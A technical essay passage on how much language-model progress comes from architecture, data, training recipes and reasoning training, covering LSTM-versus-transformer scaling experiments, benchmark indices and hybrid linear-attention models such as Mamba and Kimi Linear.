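They acknowledge that better settings could narrow the gap or even change the exponents. Similarly, researchers long believed that plain gradient descent was much worse than Adam (the optimizer behind AdamW) for training transformers, until a later study found settings that nearly closed that gap. On the other hand, the texts in these experiments were only 128 tokens long, which could understate the gap because attention's advantage over long distances would barely show.

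The sensitivity analysis that gave a range of 485 to 35,860 for the total kept the measured loss at 10<sup>16</sup> FLOPs fixed. Without that condition, the same changes to the exponent gap give a range of 17 to 2.16 million. Gundlach and colleagues reasonably prefer the narrower range, because the wider one also changes the losses they measured. The transformer and the better split of compute account for most of the gain in every case, so their majority share is much more certain than the total. But the analysis covers only errors in the exponent gap and in the assumed unavoidable loss, not the possibility that the curve bends at larger scale.

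The paper's estimate has fallen a good deal. Epoch AI's discussion quotes an earlier version, with gains of 6.3 at 10<sup>15</sup> FLOPs, 26 at 3 × 10<sup>16</sup> and more than 20,000 at 10<sup>23</sup>. The current estimate of 3,360 is for a smaller budget, but on the current curves it would only about double at 10<sup>23</sup> FLOPs, so most of the reduction seems to come from revised measurements.

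The experiments by Gundlach and colleagues seem too small to be conclusive, but some writers treat the result as settled. Economists often model AI capability as the quality of algorithms multiplied by training compute. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) says that Gundlach and colleagues "show conclusively" that this model is wrong, and considers an extreme alternative in which better algorithms help only while there is enough compute to use them.

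### Is 22,000 the right total to explain?

Ho and colleagues' total of 22,000 is about 6.5 times Gundlach and colleagues' 3,360. Gundlach and colleagues suggest that better data, better tokenizers, many small innovations or errors in the exponents could explain the difference. But the two totals cover different periods. Ho and colleagues projected their rate over nine years, from 2014, while Gundlach and colleagues' figure of 2.1-fold growth a year implies eleven years, from 2012. Over eleven years, a halving every eight months would give about 93,000, leaving a factor of about 28 unexplained.

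The 22,000 figure may be wrong. Whitfill (2025), in *Note on Selection Bias in Observational Estimates of Algorithmic Progress*, points out that Ho and colleagues treat every laboratory in a given year as having equally good algorithms. If laboratories with better algorithms also tend to use more data, the statistical analysis will attribute some of the algorithms' effect to the data and underestimate algorithmic progress. But if better algorithms allow a laboratory to manage with less data, the analysis will overestimate it. Whitfill sees plausible arguments for both.

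He illustrated the size of the problem with simulations that used the real dataset sizes and dates. True progress of 45 percent a year appeared as 16.5 percent when the correlation between data and algorithm quality was 0.5, and as 93 percent when it was −0.5. He warned against taking the exact numbers seriously, because they depend on his assumption about how much laboratories differ.

Whitfill also gives a rough reason to think the published rate is too high. Controlled experiments put the exponent for data at about 0.37, while Ho and colleagues estimate about 0.04. The rate of progress is the yearly improvement divided by this exponent, so an exponent nine times too small would make the rate nine times too high. The factor of nine applies to the yearly growth rate, and applying it to the whole rate would reduce the total from 22,000 to about 3. Gundlach and colleagues summarize this as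 a possible reduction of about an order of magnitude, which could be misread as reducing the total to about 2,000.

A total gain of 3 is hard to believe, because Gundlach and colleagues measured a gain of 7.9 even in very small models. The factor of nine probably comes from comparing exponents fitted to different quantities. Ho and colleagues' equation generally has no term for unavoidable loss, and a curve fitted to total loss is much flatter than one fitted to reducible loss. Leaving out that term shrinks the data exponent and the yearly improvement in about the same proportion, so the ratio between them could still be roughly right. Whitfill calls his calculation a first pass and says the two exponents could differ for many other reasons.

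His general objection still stands, and a researcher who helped produce the 22,000 estimate concedes in Epoch AI's newsletter that it is potentially "quite a devastating rebuttal". Whitfill suggests, as one remedy, running experiments in which researchers choose the algorithm themselves, as Gundlach and colleagues did. Their comparison between the LSTM and the transformer therefore doesn't depend on the 22,000 estimate, but their claim to have accounted for most of historical progress does. Coming within a factor of 6.5 of an unreliable number is weak confirmation of that claim.

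### Does future progress depend on another new architecture?

Gundlach and colleagues found that the later parts they tested contributed little, so they suggest that future progress may depend on "discovering fundamentally new architectures" rather than refining existing ones.

The evidence for this is thin, because their history contains only one change of architecture. If they had started in 2018, with a transformer as the baseline, the same method would have found a total gain of about 10 by 2023, with no change of architecture unless mixture of experts counts as one. They also did not test the innovations that produced the LSTM. One transition in eleven years is very little evidence of how often such transitions happen, or whether the next would be as large.

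The Kaplan-to-Chinchilla change also counts against the forecast. It changed the training recipe and needed no new architecture, yet its gain still grew with compute over the range that matters for large models. At 2023 scale, that gain was larger than the gains from all the later parts and mixture of experts combined. If this history shows that scale-dependent improvements matter most, researchers still have no particular reason to look for them only in architecture.

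The parts the researchers tested had a small effect, but other changes short of a new architecture could have a larger one. They tested only a handful of parts, ran no experiments on data, and covered innovations only up to 2023, before reinforcement learning for reasoning became widespread. They say the gains from newer methods, including better ways of choosing the number of experts, might also grow with scale.

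Even if refinements are nearly exhausted, that wouldn't mean a better architecture exists. Progress in algorithms could slow down instead, which Gundlach and colleagues consider likely if growth in compute stalls. Their experiments compare the transformer only with the design it replaced. To find out whether another steep improvement is available, someone would have to run the same kind of scaling test on designs meant to replace the transformer.

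## What better parts, data and training have added since

Laboratories have improved their models without replacing the transformer. In small experiments, better data contributed more to these improvements than better components did. Reasoning training then raised scores on some mathematics and science tests by about as much as a tenfold increase in training compute would. Each contribution is harder to measure at the leading companies, because they disclose little about how they design their models.

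### Old recipes with new data

Dwarkesh Patel and Han (2026) tried to separate the effects of components and data by experiment. For each year from 2019 to 2025, they picked one public dataset and one openly published model recipe, which covers both components and training settings. The recipes run from GPT-2 to OLMo-2, an open model from the research institute Ai2. The oldest dataset, OpenWebText, has about 9 billion tokens from web pages that Reddit users had linked and upvoted. The newest, UltraFineWeb, is far larger, drawn from across the web and filtered with much more sophisticated methods. Patel and Han trained models from scratch on combinations of recipe and dataset, using 10<sup>17</sup> to 10<sup>19</sup> FLOPs of compute.

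They scored each model on OLMES, a set of ten fairly easy benchmarks made up mostly of multiple-choice questions, because the models had learned from different text and couldn't be compared by loss. For each budget they tried several model sizes and kept the best. They report the results as compute-equivalent gains at equal scores.

| Change from 2019 to 2025 | Gain per year | Gain over six years |
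|---|---|---|
| Model recipe alone | 1.24 | 3.7 |
| Dataset alone | 1.51 | 12.0 |
| Product of the two | 1.87 | 44 |
| Both changed together, as measured | 1.57 | 15 |

At 10<sup>19</sup> FLOPs, the new data was worth about three times as much as the new recipe. But every recipe in the study used a transformer, so the study compared better data with better parts and training within one architecture. It did not measure what replacing the transformer would add.

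The measured joint gain is only a third of the product of the separate gains. Patel and Han compared the 2019 recipe on 2019 data with the 2025 recipe on 2025 data and found a gain of 1.57 times a year, or about 15 times over six years. If the separate gains start from the same baseline, the new recipe adds a factor of only about 1.25 once the new data is in place, while the new data adds a factor of about 4 once the new recipe is in place. The share of the gain credited to each therefore depends on which is counted first.

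Patel and Han nevertheless call the two gains mostly independent. They trained all 49 combinations at 3.16 × 10<sup>18</sup> FLOPs and found that a fixed number of points for each recipe, plus a fixed number for each dataset, explained 88 percent of the variation in scores. This is compatible with the shortfall. Effects that add in points of score multiply in compute only if each extra point requires the same multiple of compute, which may well not be true of these curves. The results are also noisy because each combination was trained only once.

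### How far the result carries to large models

The largest budget in these experiments is less than a thousandth of what a notable model used in 2023. Patel and Han suspect that filtering matters less for larger models. A small model has little capacity, so junk in its training text crowds out useful material, while a large model can absorb almost everything. Heavy filtering also leaves less text, so a large model would have to train on the same text dozens of times, which in practice works worse than using a bigger dataset of lower average quality. The shortage is worse because companies train models on up to 100 times as much text as the Chinchilla split recommends. They do this because a smaller model with more training is cheaper to run.

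The choice of benchmark matters too. Models trained on the Pile, a dataset with many medical papers, legal opinions and computer programs, scored much worse than models trained on the older OpenWebText, probably because such text helps little with general questions in English. The Pile models might have scored higher on programming tests.

The gain from the recipe is less certain than the gain from the data. Patel and Han tuned mainly the peak learning rate by testing a few model sizes and fitting a formula to the results. For OLMo-2, they could use settings that Ai2 had published for small models. They expect the true uncertainty about the recipes to exceed their error bars, and one result supports this. The recipe from GPT-NeoX, a later open model, beat GPT-2's at every budget except the largest, where it lost.

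Their joint gain, 15-fold over six years, is also far below earlier estimates. Ho and colleagues' rate of about threefold a year would compound to about 729-fold over the same period. Patel and Han note that many changes may help only at larger scale or on longer texts. They also note that they held the tokenizer fixed and that a different recipe or dataset could have changed the result. They could test only what developers had published. Epoch AI's *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities* quotes Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, as saying that every leading company regularly finds its own improvements, most of them small but a few of about tenfold.

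### Components that make large training runs possible

Patel and Han argue that work on components was still important, mainly because it made larger amounts of compute usable at all. As models and clusters of chips grow, the error signal can explode or vanish, memory can run out, and training can become too slow to finish. Mixture of experts, better placement of the normalization steps and FlashAttention all raise such limits, but experiments too small to reach those limits will show little or no benefit from these techniques.

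Memory for long texts is a clear example. Each layer of a transformer runs several attention calculations, called heads, side by side. As the model writes, it stores a key and a value for every earlier token in every head of every layer. In a model with 80 layers, 64 heads per layer, and 128 two-byte numbers in each key and each value, each token needs 2 × 80 × 64 × 128 × 2 bytes, or about 2.6 megabytes. A text of 100,000 tokens therefore needs 262 gigabytes, more than three 80-gigabyte chips can hold.

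If all 64 heads share one set of keys and values, the requirement falls to about 4 gigabytes. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* recounts that this method, which dates from 2019, made long texts practical but worsened the model's performance. Later variants recovered most of the loss while keeping memory use low. One shares keys and values within groups of heads, and with eight groups the example needs 33 gigabytes. Llama 3, one of the recipes that Patel and Han drew on, uses this grouped method, but their measure doesn't count it because it saves memory and running costs, not training compute.

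Training stability is another example. Even at their small scale, Patel and Han saw spikes in the loss, the measure of the model's error, when they trained their version of GPT-3 on the Pile. A forum comment titled *I believe open data pretty strongly contradicts your claims* describes MuonClip, a recent optimizer that limits how large attention scores can grow, and reports a run of 15.5 trillion tokens with no loss spikes.

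A component with a measured gain of 1 can therefore still be necessary for the large run to succeed. This makes it harder to divide credit between compute and algorithms, because some of the progress that analyses attribute to compute depended on components that let laboratories use that compute.

### Is most algorithmic progress really data progress?

A year before Patel and Han's study, the AI researcher Beren Millidge proposed much the same experiment in *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress* (2025) and bet that most of the gain would come from the data. Forecasters usually divide progress into compute and "algorithmic progress", which covers whatever compute doesn't explain. Millidge argues that this remainder is largely better data, and that calling it "algorithmic" misleads people about what drives the field.

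Millidge's main example compares Llama 2, which Meta released in 2023, with Alibaba's Qwen3 of 2025. He considers their architecture and training practically identical, yet Qwen3 performs far better. Llama 2 learned mostly from loosely filtered web pages, while Qwen3 learned from vast amounts of synthetic mathematics, code and exam-style questions that resemble the tests used to measure models. He compares this to the Flynn effect, the long rise in average IQ scores. A child drilled for an exam will beat an equally gifted child who has never seen one. He adds that Llama 2 would probably still do better on obscure forum posts from 2008, but nobody tests models on those.

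The comparison between Qwen3 and Llama 2 doesn't isolate the effect of data quality. Millidge acknowledges that Qwen3's datasets were also bigger, and training on more tokens takes more compute. The largest Qwen3 model is also a mixture of experts, which Llama 2 was not. His other evidence is the money that AI laboratories spend on data. Two suppliers, Scale AI and Surge AI, each had revenue of around $1 billion, most of it, as far as he could tell, from these laboratories. He admits that he has no detailed evidence. He also makes an exception for reasoning training, which he considers a real algorithmic advance, though one that depends heavily on its datasets.

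Patel and Han's result supports his conclusion, but they used different data from the kind he emphasizes. Most of their datasets are different selections from the same public web crawl. They did not test synthetic text, examples that experts wrote for training, or the practice environments that laboratories build for reinforcement learning.

Anson Ho, lead author on the 22,000-fold estimate, assessed Millidge's argument in Epoch AI's newsletter. His best guess is that software improves tenfold a year, with a range of 2 to 50 times. At the tenfold rate, software would have improved about a million-fold in the nearly six years between GPT-2 and DeepSeek-V3, which he finds hard to explain by changes in algorithms alone. He thinks Millidge's strongest point concerns synthetic data and distillation, in which a small model learns from a larger one's output. DistilBERT, an early example from 2019,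 kept 97 percent of the larger model's performance with 3 percent of the training compute, a more than 30-fold gain in training efficiency.

That figure leaves out the compute that went into the teacher. Distillation reduces the compute needed for existing abilities, but doesn't by itself improve the best model. Ho notes that some studies tried to exclude distilled models and synthetic data and still found very fast progress, so he isn't convinced that data can explain all of it. He considers both data and changes whose gains grow with scale plausible explanations. For the most recent progress he favors data, because models had improved over the previous year without much growth in training compute.

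The LSTM and transformer experiments can't settle this, because they measured loss on a fixed body of web text. Training on mathematics or programming data can greatly improve a model's scores on those subjects while doing little for its ability to predict an average web page. A coauthor of those experiments made a similar point in a discussion of Beren Millidge's post, writing that many specific changes produce many specific differences in ability, which are hard to add up in one unit.

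Researchers also disagree about how far better data can take the transformer. The supply of web text limits what filtering can achieve, and Patel and Han leave open whether synthetic text can extend that supply. Millidge expects that covering every human skill with expert examples and practice environments would be slow and extremely expensive. He takes the need for so much tailored data as a sign that today's systems lack something essential about learning. But a reply to Millidge suggests that companies could keep finding valuable skills their models lack and building training for them into the next model. This might automate most jobs within a decade or so, even if AI never learned as efficiently as people do. Which view is right depends on how widely models generalize from what they practice, and this is hard for outsiders to judge because the companies keep their training data secret.

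### Reasoning training

OpenAI released o1, the first model to go through reinforcement learning for reasoning, in September 2024. Anson Ho and Arden Berg estimated the compute-equivalent gain from this training in Epoch AI's *Quantifying the algorithmic improvement from reasoning models* (2025). They fitted an S-shaped curve to the training compute and benchmark scores of OpenAI's GPT models and used it to calculate the gain.

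On GPQA Diamond, a set of doctoral-level science questions, o1 had a gain of about 9 over GPT-4o. The estimates for OpenAI's and Anthropic's models on that test and two mathematics benchmarks mostly fell between 1 and 100, with a central value around 10. The extra training probably increased the compute used by less than 20 percent.

Ho and Berg suggest that this gain is plausibly larger than the transformer's, at least on these benchmarks. That is true on Ho and colleagues' low estimate for the transformer, but not on the much higher one from the LSTM experiments. The two gains are also measured differently, the transformer's by loss and reasoning's by tests that suit it. Reasoning made essentially no difference on about a tenth of the benchmarks Ho and Berg examined. Scores barely changed on a test of guessing where a photograph was taken and on a test of writing fiction. Improvement was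 greatest in subjects such as mathematics, where a program can check the answer.

The estimate also depends on guesses about which earlier model each reasoning model was built from. Ho and Berg assume, for instance, that Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet is Claude 3.5 Sonnet with reasoning training. Because Claude 3.7 can answer with or without extended thinking, they could separate the effect of the training itself from the effect of thinking longer. On a logarithmic scale, each accounted for about half the gain, or a factor of roughly 3.

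Thinking longer costs money each time a model is used. Even without extended thinking, Claude 3.7 wrote two to three times as many tokens as Claude 3.5. Extended thinking multiplied that by another 10 to 20, so Claude 3.7 could write 20 to 60 times as many tokens per question as Claude 3.5.

To compare long reasoning with a bigger training run, take some invented figures. Suppose that a model cost $100 million to train and that each answer costs 1 cent, or 15 cents with long reasoning. A training run ten times as large would cost $900 million more. If the laboratory split the extra compute evenly between size and data, the model would be about 3.2 times as large, and an answer would cost about 3.2 cents. Long reasoning would be cheaper in total up to about 7.6 billion answers, and the bigger model would be cheaper beyond that. But the bigger model may not be an option in practice, because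 Ho and Berg doubt that enough text exists for training runs many orders of magnitude larger.

The philosopher Toby Ord has argued that these costs will be a lasting burden, because a company pays them for each use and can't spread them over all users as it does with training costs. Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden* agrees with much of his analysis but argues that the cost of reaching any given level of ability falls rapidly. Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2025), in *The Price of Progress*, found support for both positions. Much of the recent progress on advanced benchmarks required more expensive models, while the price of reaching a fixed score fell very fast. Redwood Research's *Distinguish between inference scaling and "larger tasks use more compute"* attributes part of the rise in spending to models completing larger tasks, which naturally take more computation,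 and concludes that most recent progress probably doesn't rest on unsustainable running costs.

### The recent pace, and who can explain it

The broadest measure of recent progress is the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines dozens of benchmarks into one scale. It is useful because individual benchmarks stop being informative once models score close to 100 percent. The index treats tests much as examiners do when students have sat different papers, and estimates the ability of each model and the difficulty of each benchmark together:

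$$\text{expected score} = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-\alpha_b (C_m - D_b)}}$$

Here $C_m$ is the model's capability, $D_b$ is the benchmark's difficulty, and $\alpha_b$ sets how sharply scores on that benchmark rise with capability. A model whose capability equals a benchmark's difficulty should score 50 percent. The units are arbitrary, and Epoch AI set Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. When it launched the index, it found that 5 points corresponded roughly to a doubling in the length of the tasks models could complete, as the research organization METR measures it.

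GPT-5 came out in August 2025. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, and it scored 167, so the best score rose by about 16 points a year. Epoch AI finds a similar trend of 14 points a year since the first reasoning models, compared with 6 a year for models without reasoning.

Reasoning training doesn't seem to explain the whole difference. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* dates the acceleration to April 2024, five months before o1, and models without reasoning were also improving faster by then. On Epoch's figures, the best of them gained almost nothing between GPT-4 in March 2023 and Claude 3 Opus in February 2024, then 11 points in the following year. The margins of error are several points wide, so none of these dates is exact.

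High scores also don't guarantee equally good work. Companies can train for the benchmarks, which inflates the index. In November 2026 Epoch AI tested the two models then leading the index, Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, on tasks from its own staff's work. Neither met its standard for an employee, according to its *Our latest work*.

The index can sometimes isolate the cause of an improvement in open models. DeepSeek released V3 in December 2024 and, less than a month later, R1, which has the same architecture but added reasoning training. V3 scored 133 and R1 scored 140, a gain of more than a year's progress at the pace of models without reasoning. The effect of reasoning training may have been larger than this, because V3 was trained partly on the output of an earlier version of R1.

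Nobody outside the companies can make this comparison for the models at the top of the index. The index's method, as *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* explains, uses only benchmark scores, not compute data, so it can't show how much compute, data, training and architecture each contributed. Even estimates of training compute are scarce for recent closed models. Epoch AI's *AI software progress* reports that GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5, although it scored 12 points higher, and that OpenAI had focused on further training a smaller model. OpenAI has not made public whether the network's design also changed. Its *GPT-6 Astra* attributes that model to years of research and big bets on pretraining, reinforcement learning and alignment, which could describe an ordinary transformer or a new architecture.

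## What happened to the proposed replacements for the transformer

No published model near the frontier has dropped attention completely, but several now use full attention in only a minority of their layers. In the best-controlled tests, these hybrids match or slightly beat ordinary transformers, and they run much faster on long texts. None of the tests shows an advantage that clearly grows with compute, whereas the transformer's advantage over the LSTM seems to have grown that way.

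### The cost that rivals try to remove

The computation attention requires grows with the square of the text's length, but this hardly matters for short texts. In a standard transformer layer of width *d*, each token is a list of *d* numbers. Applying the layer's weights takes about 12*d*² multiplications per token, however long the text is. Comparing the token with *n* earlier ones takes about *nd* more, and averaging their values takes another *nd*. Attention therefore takes as many multiplications as the weights do when *n* is 6*d*, which is about 25,000 tokens for a width of 4,096. At that width, attention adds about 8 percent to the work after 2,000 tokens. After a million, it takes about 40 times as much work as everything else in the layer.

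The memory needed to store keys and values also grows with the length of the text. Merrill, Li and colleagues (2026) calculate in *Olmo Hybrid* that even with the grouped method, a single attention layer needs 128 megabytes for a text of 32,000 tokens, while the recurrent layer they propose as a replacement needs about 1 megabyte at any length.

### How a fixed-size state works

Linear attention achieves this by dropping the softmax. Without it, the output at position *t* is a sum of the values so far, each weighted by how well its key matches the current query:

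$$o_t = \sum_{i \le t} v_i\,(k_i^{\top} q_t) = \Big(\sum_{i \le t} v_i k_i^{\top}\Big)\, q_t = S_t\, q_t$$

The query is the same in every term, so it can move outside the sum. The remaining sum is a matrix $S_t$ whose size doesn't depend on the length of the text. Each new token adds $v_t k_t^{\top}$ to it, and the model can then discard that token's key and value.

The price is exact recall. Suppose that every key has length 1 and the model later looks up the value it stored under the key $k_j$:

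$$S\,k_j = v_j + \sum_{i \ne j} (k_i^{\top} k_j)\, v_i$$

The first term is the right answer, and the rest is interference from the other items in the state. The interference vanishes if the other keys are all at right angles to $k_j$, but a space of 128 dimensions has room for only 128 directions at right angles to one another. If the keys point in random directions, their squared overlap averages 1/128, so about 128 other items produce interference as large as the answer. Trained models have better keys than random ones and many such matrices, but each matrix has limited capacity. Full attention avoids the problem because it stores every key separately, and the softmax can give nearly all the weight to the best match.

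Newer versions manage the limited space better. Merrill and colleagues use Gated DeltaNet, which updates the state like this:

$$S_t = \alpha_t\, S_{t-1}\,(I - 2\beta_t k_t k_t^{\top}) + v_t k_t^{\top}$$

$\alpha_t$ shrinks the whole state a little, while the bracket changes only what the state holds under the current key. When $\beta_t$ is one half, the layer erases the old value before it writes the new one. If a story moves a character from Paris to Rome, a later lookup returns Rome, whereas plain linear attention would return a blend of the two. When $\beta_t$ is close to 1, the old value changes sign, so the layer can track whether someone has flipped a switch an odd or even number of times. Transformers are known to be weak at following a long series of changes in order.

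State-space models such as Mamba reach a similar design from control theory:

$$h_t = A_t h_{t-1} + B_t x_t \qquad\qquad y_t = C_t h_t$$

Here $x_t$ is the input and $h_t$ is the state. $A_t$ sets how much of the old state is kept, $B_t$ how much of the input enters, and $C_t$ what the layer reads out. They resemble the LSTM's gates, but an LSTM computes its gates partly from its previous output, so it has to finish each step before it starts the next. Mamba computes them from the current input alone, so the hardware can merge steps. If the state is a single number, applying the step $a_1h + b_1$ and then the step $a_2h + b_2$ gives $(a_2a_1)h + (a_2b_1 + b_2)$, which has the same form as one step. The hardware can therefore merge neighboring steps in pairs, then merge the results in pairs, and so on, finishing a thousand steps in about ten rounds. This removes the LSTM's main disadvantage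 in training while keeping its constant memory.

### Comparisons with the same data

Many reported improvements to the transformer have disappeared when tested in a different setting. In *Do Transformer Modifications Transfer Across Implementations and Applications?*, Narang and colleagues (2021) rebuilt a large number of published modifications in one codebase and found that most gave no meaningful improvement. Most of those that helped were minor changes or had been developed in the same codebase. A new design's advantage over the transformer is therefore most believable when both get the same data and similar tuning.

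*An Empirical Study of Mamba-based Language Models* (Waleffe, Byeon and colleagues, 2024) compared a transformer with Mamba and its successor, Mamba-2, using models of about 8 billion weights. One test gave each model a phone book and asked for one person's number. The transformer was almost always right for phone books of up to 4,096 tokens, the longest text in its training. Mamba and Mamba-2 began to fail beyond about 500 tokens, and more training didn't fix this. Their wrong answers often shared several digits with the right one, so the state held an inexact copy of each entry.

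The pure Mamba models had learned about as much as the transformer from the same text, though. On MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering many subjects, Mamba-2 scored 29 percent and the transformer 46 percent after 1.1 trillion tokens of training. When Waleffe and colleagues removed the answer choices from the prompt and compared the probabilities each model gave to the full text of the answers, Mamba-2 scored 38 percent and the transformer 39. Mamba-2's low score on the ordinary version apparently came from difficulty matching answers to their letters. After 3.5 trillion tokens, the gap on that version had narrowed to 1.4 points.

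A hybrid with only 4 attention layers out of 56 beat the transformer on all 12 standard tasks, averaging 55.8 against 53.2. Those few attention layers were enough to restore exact lookup. After extra training on long texts, the hybrid could look up numbers perfectly in a phone book of more than 150,000 tokens. Three tests that required combining several documents remained difficult for the hybrids trained on long texts.

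Merrill and colleagues ran a stronger test in 2026. They took Olmo 3, an open transformer with 7 billion weights, replaced three quarters of its attention layers with Gated DeltaNet, and trained the result on up to 6 trillion tokens. The replaced layers used sliding-window attention, which covers only the most recent 4,096 tokens, so the baseline already saved compute on attention. The hybrid matched Olmo 3's loss on web text with 35 percent fewer tokens and its MMLU score with 49 percent fewer. These savings correspond to compute-equivalent gains of about 1.5 and 2, comparable to what Gundlach and colleagues measured for a better optimizer or a better position for the normalization step.

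Some of the other results were mixed. After the main training run, the hybrid was about 2.5 points worse than the transformer on programming, and it caught up only after a further stage of training whose recipe also differed slightly. On RULER, a test of finding and combining information in long texts, the hybrid scored 85.0 at 64,000 tokens and the transformer scored 70.9. But Merrill and colleagues had also used a different method to adapt the hybrid to long texts. With the transformer's method, the hybrid scored 76.9, so the architecture accounts for less than half of the gap.

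They also trained smaller models of several designs on the same data. The scores below are average prediction errors on mathematics, code and question answering, in bits per byte of text, so lower is better.

| Design | 60 million weights | 370 million | 1 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer | 1.155 | 0.839 | 0.682 |
| Mamba-2 only | 1.146 | 0.843 | 0.718 |
| Mamba-2, with attention in every fourth layer | 1.130 | 0.828 | 0.698 |
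| Gated DeltaNet only | 1.080 | 0.795 | 0.677 |
| Gated DeltaNet, with attention in every fourth layer | 1.077 | 0.799 | 0.669 |

The best hybrid's lead over the transformer falls from 0.078 to 0.013 as the models grow. This trend is uncertain because the models in each column differ somewhat in size, but it gives no sign that the hybrid's advantage widens with scale. Merrill and colleagues also found the two architectures' scaling exponents statistically indistinguishable. Combining their best estimates for model size and data into a single exponent for compute gives about 0.115 for the transformer and about 0.111 for the hybrid. By comparison, Gundlach and colleagues' exponent for the early transformer was about a third larger than the LSTM's.

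Merrill and colleagues nevertheless project that the hybrid's savings in training tokens will grow from a factor of 1.3 at 1 billion weights to 1.9 at 70 billion. This projection extends their curves to models far larger than those used to fit them. At 10<sup>22</sup> FLOPs, the margin of error on the hybrid's predicted advantage in loss includes zero. For now, the hybrid looks more like a good component, worth a factor of two at most, than an advance as large as the transformer.

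The Chinese company Moonshot AI reported a clearer gain in ability. In *Kimi Linear*, Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2025) trained a hybrid with 48 billion weights, 3 billion of them active, and a version with full attention, using the same recipe for both. After 1.4 trillion tokens, the hybrid scored 51.0 on a harder version of MMLU, against 47.2 for full attention, and 84.3 against 81.3 on RULER at 128,000 tokens. Another hybrid, built with Gated DeltaNet, scored 47.9 and 80.5, about level with full attention. Almost all of the gain therefore came from Moonshot's own linear layer, Kimi Delta Attention, rather than from mixing in linear layers as such.

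*Linear Attention Architectures* (2026) offers some support for Moonshot's layer, which had the lowest loss of the designs the paper compared at 350 million weights. But switching from the AdamW optimizer to the newer Muon lowered the hybrids' loss by 0.03 to 0.06, while the best and worst hybrids under AdamW differed by only 0.05.

### What happened at larger scale

MiniMax, another Chinese company, adopted a hybrid early and then abandoned it. Its MiniMax-Text-01 used full attention in only one layer out of eight, and *The End of Transformers?* (Fichtl, Bohn and colleagues, 2025) found it competitive with leading models at its release. But the company went back to full attention in every layer for its M2 model in October 2025. *Why Did MiniMax M2 End Up as a Full Attention Model?* (MiniMax, 2025) explains that the company's small hybrids had done as well as full attention on standard benchmarks,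 but at larger scale the hybrid had clear deficits in multi-hop reasoning, which requires connecting several pieces of information. The team built a test for that weakness and improved the hybrid until the gap seemed to close, but couldn't tell whether other weaknesses would appear in an even larger model.

This is a reason for caution about the favorable tests above, which rely on the same sort of benchmarks. The concern may not apply fully to newer hybrids, because MiniMax's linear layers faded their state at a rate that didn't depend on the text and couldn't overwrite a particular item. MiniMax also published no figures for the deficit.

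The company has since changed course again. According to VentureBeat's *MiniMax teases upcoming M3 model with new sparse attention mechanism*, M3 uses sparse attention, in which each token attends to a selected subset of earlier tokens. This avoids compressing the earlier tokens into a fixed-size state, but the selection may miss something important. Hugging Face's *MiniMax Goes Sparse* (2026) reports the company's claim that M3's attention reads a million-token text 9.7 times as fast and writes 15.6 times as fast.

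Moonshot AI instead scaled up its hybrid. The abstract of its technical report, *Kimi K3* (2026), describes a model with 2.8 trillion weights, of which 104 billion are active for each token. The model has three layers of Kimi Delta Attention for each layer of full attention, according to a summary by arxiviq, also titled *Kimi K3*. *Kimi K3 reveals how a giant frontier AI model works* reports that K3 ranked third on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, and first among open models, at its release in July 2026. Less than a year earlier, Fichtl and colleagues had concluded that alternatives to full attention would not compete at the frontier for the foreseeable future. They were too pessimistic about hybrids, although they had allowed that frontier models might adopt some hybrid elements.

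K3's success shows that a hybrid can work at this scale, but not how much the hybrid design contributed. Moonshot claims that K3 has about 2.5 times the scaling efficiency of its previous model, K2, but that gain also comes from better data, a new training recipe, a sparser mixture of experts and a new way of passing information between layers.

K3 is one of several such models. *Accelerating Long-Context Decoding in Large-Scale Hybrid LLMs Without Retraining* (2026) lists Alibaba's Qwen3.5, Google's Gemma 4 and OpenAI's gpt-oss among the models that mix a minority of full-attention layers with layers that need less computation. In Gemma 4, those other layers use sliding-window attention, so its design is still close to an ordinary transformer. *LeapQuant* (2026) describes versions of GLM-5.3 and Qwen3.8 that pair linear attention with sparse attention. All of these models are open. OpenAI,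 Anthropic and Google disclose too little about their leading closed models to show whether those models also mix attention types.

The largest benefits are in speed and memory use. Kimi Linear stores up to 75 percent fewer keys and values, as one would expect if three out of four layers need none, and generates text up to six times as fast at a million tokens. A three-to-one hybrid cuts full-attention computation to a quarter, but that computation still grows with the square of the text's length. *Accelerating Long-Context Decoding* finds that the remaining full-attention layers take up most of the time per token on long texts. There is little to gain on short texts, since linear attention becomes faster only from about 8,000 tokens, according to *Kronecker Delta Rule for Long Context Linear Attention* (2026).

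An architecture that processes long texts more efficiently can still improve a model's ability indirectly, because it lets a laboratory run longer reasoning and more reinforcement learning attempts with the same compute.

Whether K3 has replaced the transformer is partly a matter of definition. *Kimi K3 reveals how a giant frontier AI model works* calls it a mixture-of-experts transformer, while Merrill and colleagues describe hybrids as a fundamentally different architecture. Calling K3 a new architecture seems fair because most of its layers carry information between tokens through a recurrent state, though it keeps much of the transformer. This ambiguity could complicate a public bet between the researchers Sasha Rush and Jonathan Frankle on whether transformers will still lead in 2027.

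### Chips and software

Sara Hooker argues in *The Hardware Lottery* (2020) that a research idea can win because it suits the available chips and software, even if it isn't better than its rivals. Today's AI chips are fastest at multiplying large matrices, which favors attention over networks that have to work step by step.

Mamba's history fits her argument. Waleffe and colleagues found that the original took almost three times as long to train as Mamba-2 at 8 billion weights. Fichtl and colleagues explain that Mamba-2 is a little less flexible so that it can train more efficiently on modern chips. Software creates similar pressure. To generate text faster, companies often have a small model draft several continuations, which the large model checks together. *Every Attention Matters* (2025) reports that existing software for linear attention couldn't check a branching set of drafts, so its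 team had to write new code. MiniMax also cited immature software as a reason to keep full attention. Moonshot had to develop its own way to reuse K3's computation when many requests begin with the same text.

For linear recurrence, these obstacles now look temporary. Waleffe and colleagues' hybrid used 29.9 percent of the chips' peak speed in training, compared with 30.7 percent for the transformer. Merrill and colleagues' hybrid trained slightly faster than Olmo 3 in early measurements. AI may also make it easier to adapt software to new designs. Moonshot says that an early version of K3 did most of its team's work optimizing kernels, the low-level programs that run a model's operations on a chip.

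Hooker's argument is stronger for designs that fit today's chips so badly that nobody trains them at scale. Such designs are never included in matched comparisons, so the close results between transformers and their rivals don't show how well these designs would perform.

### Why the results are so close

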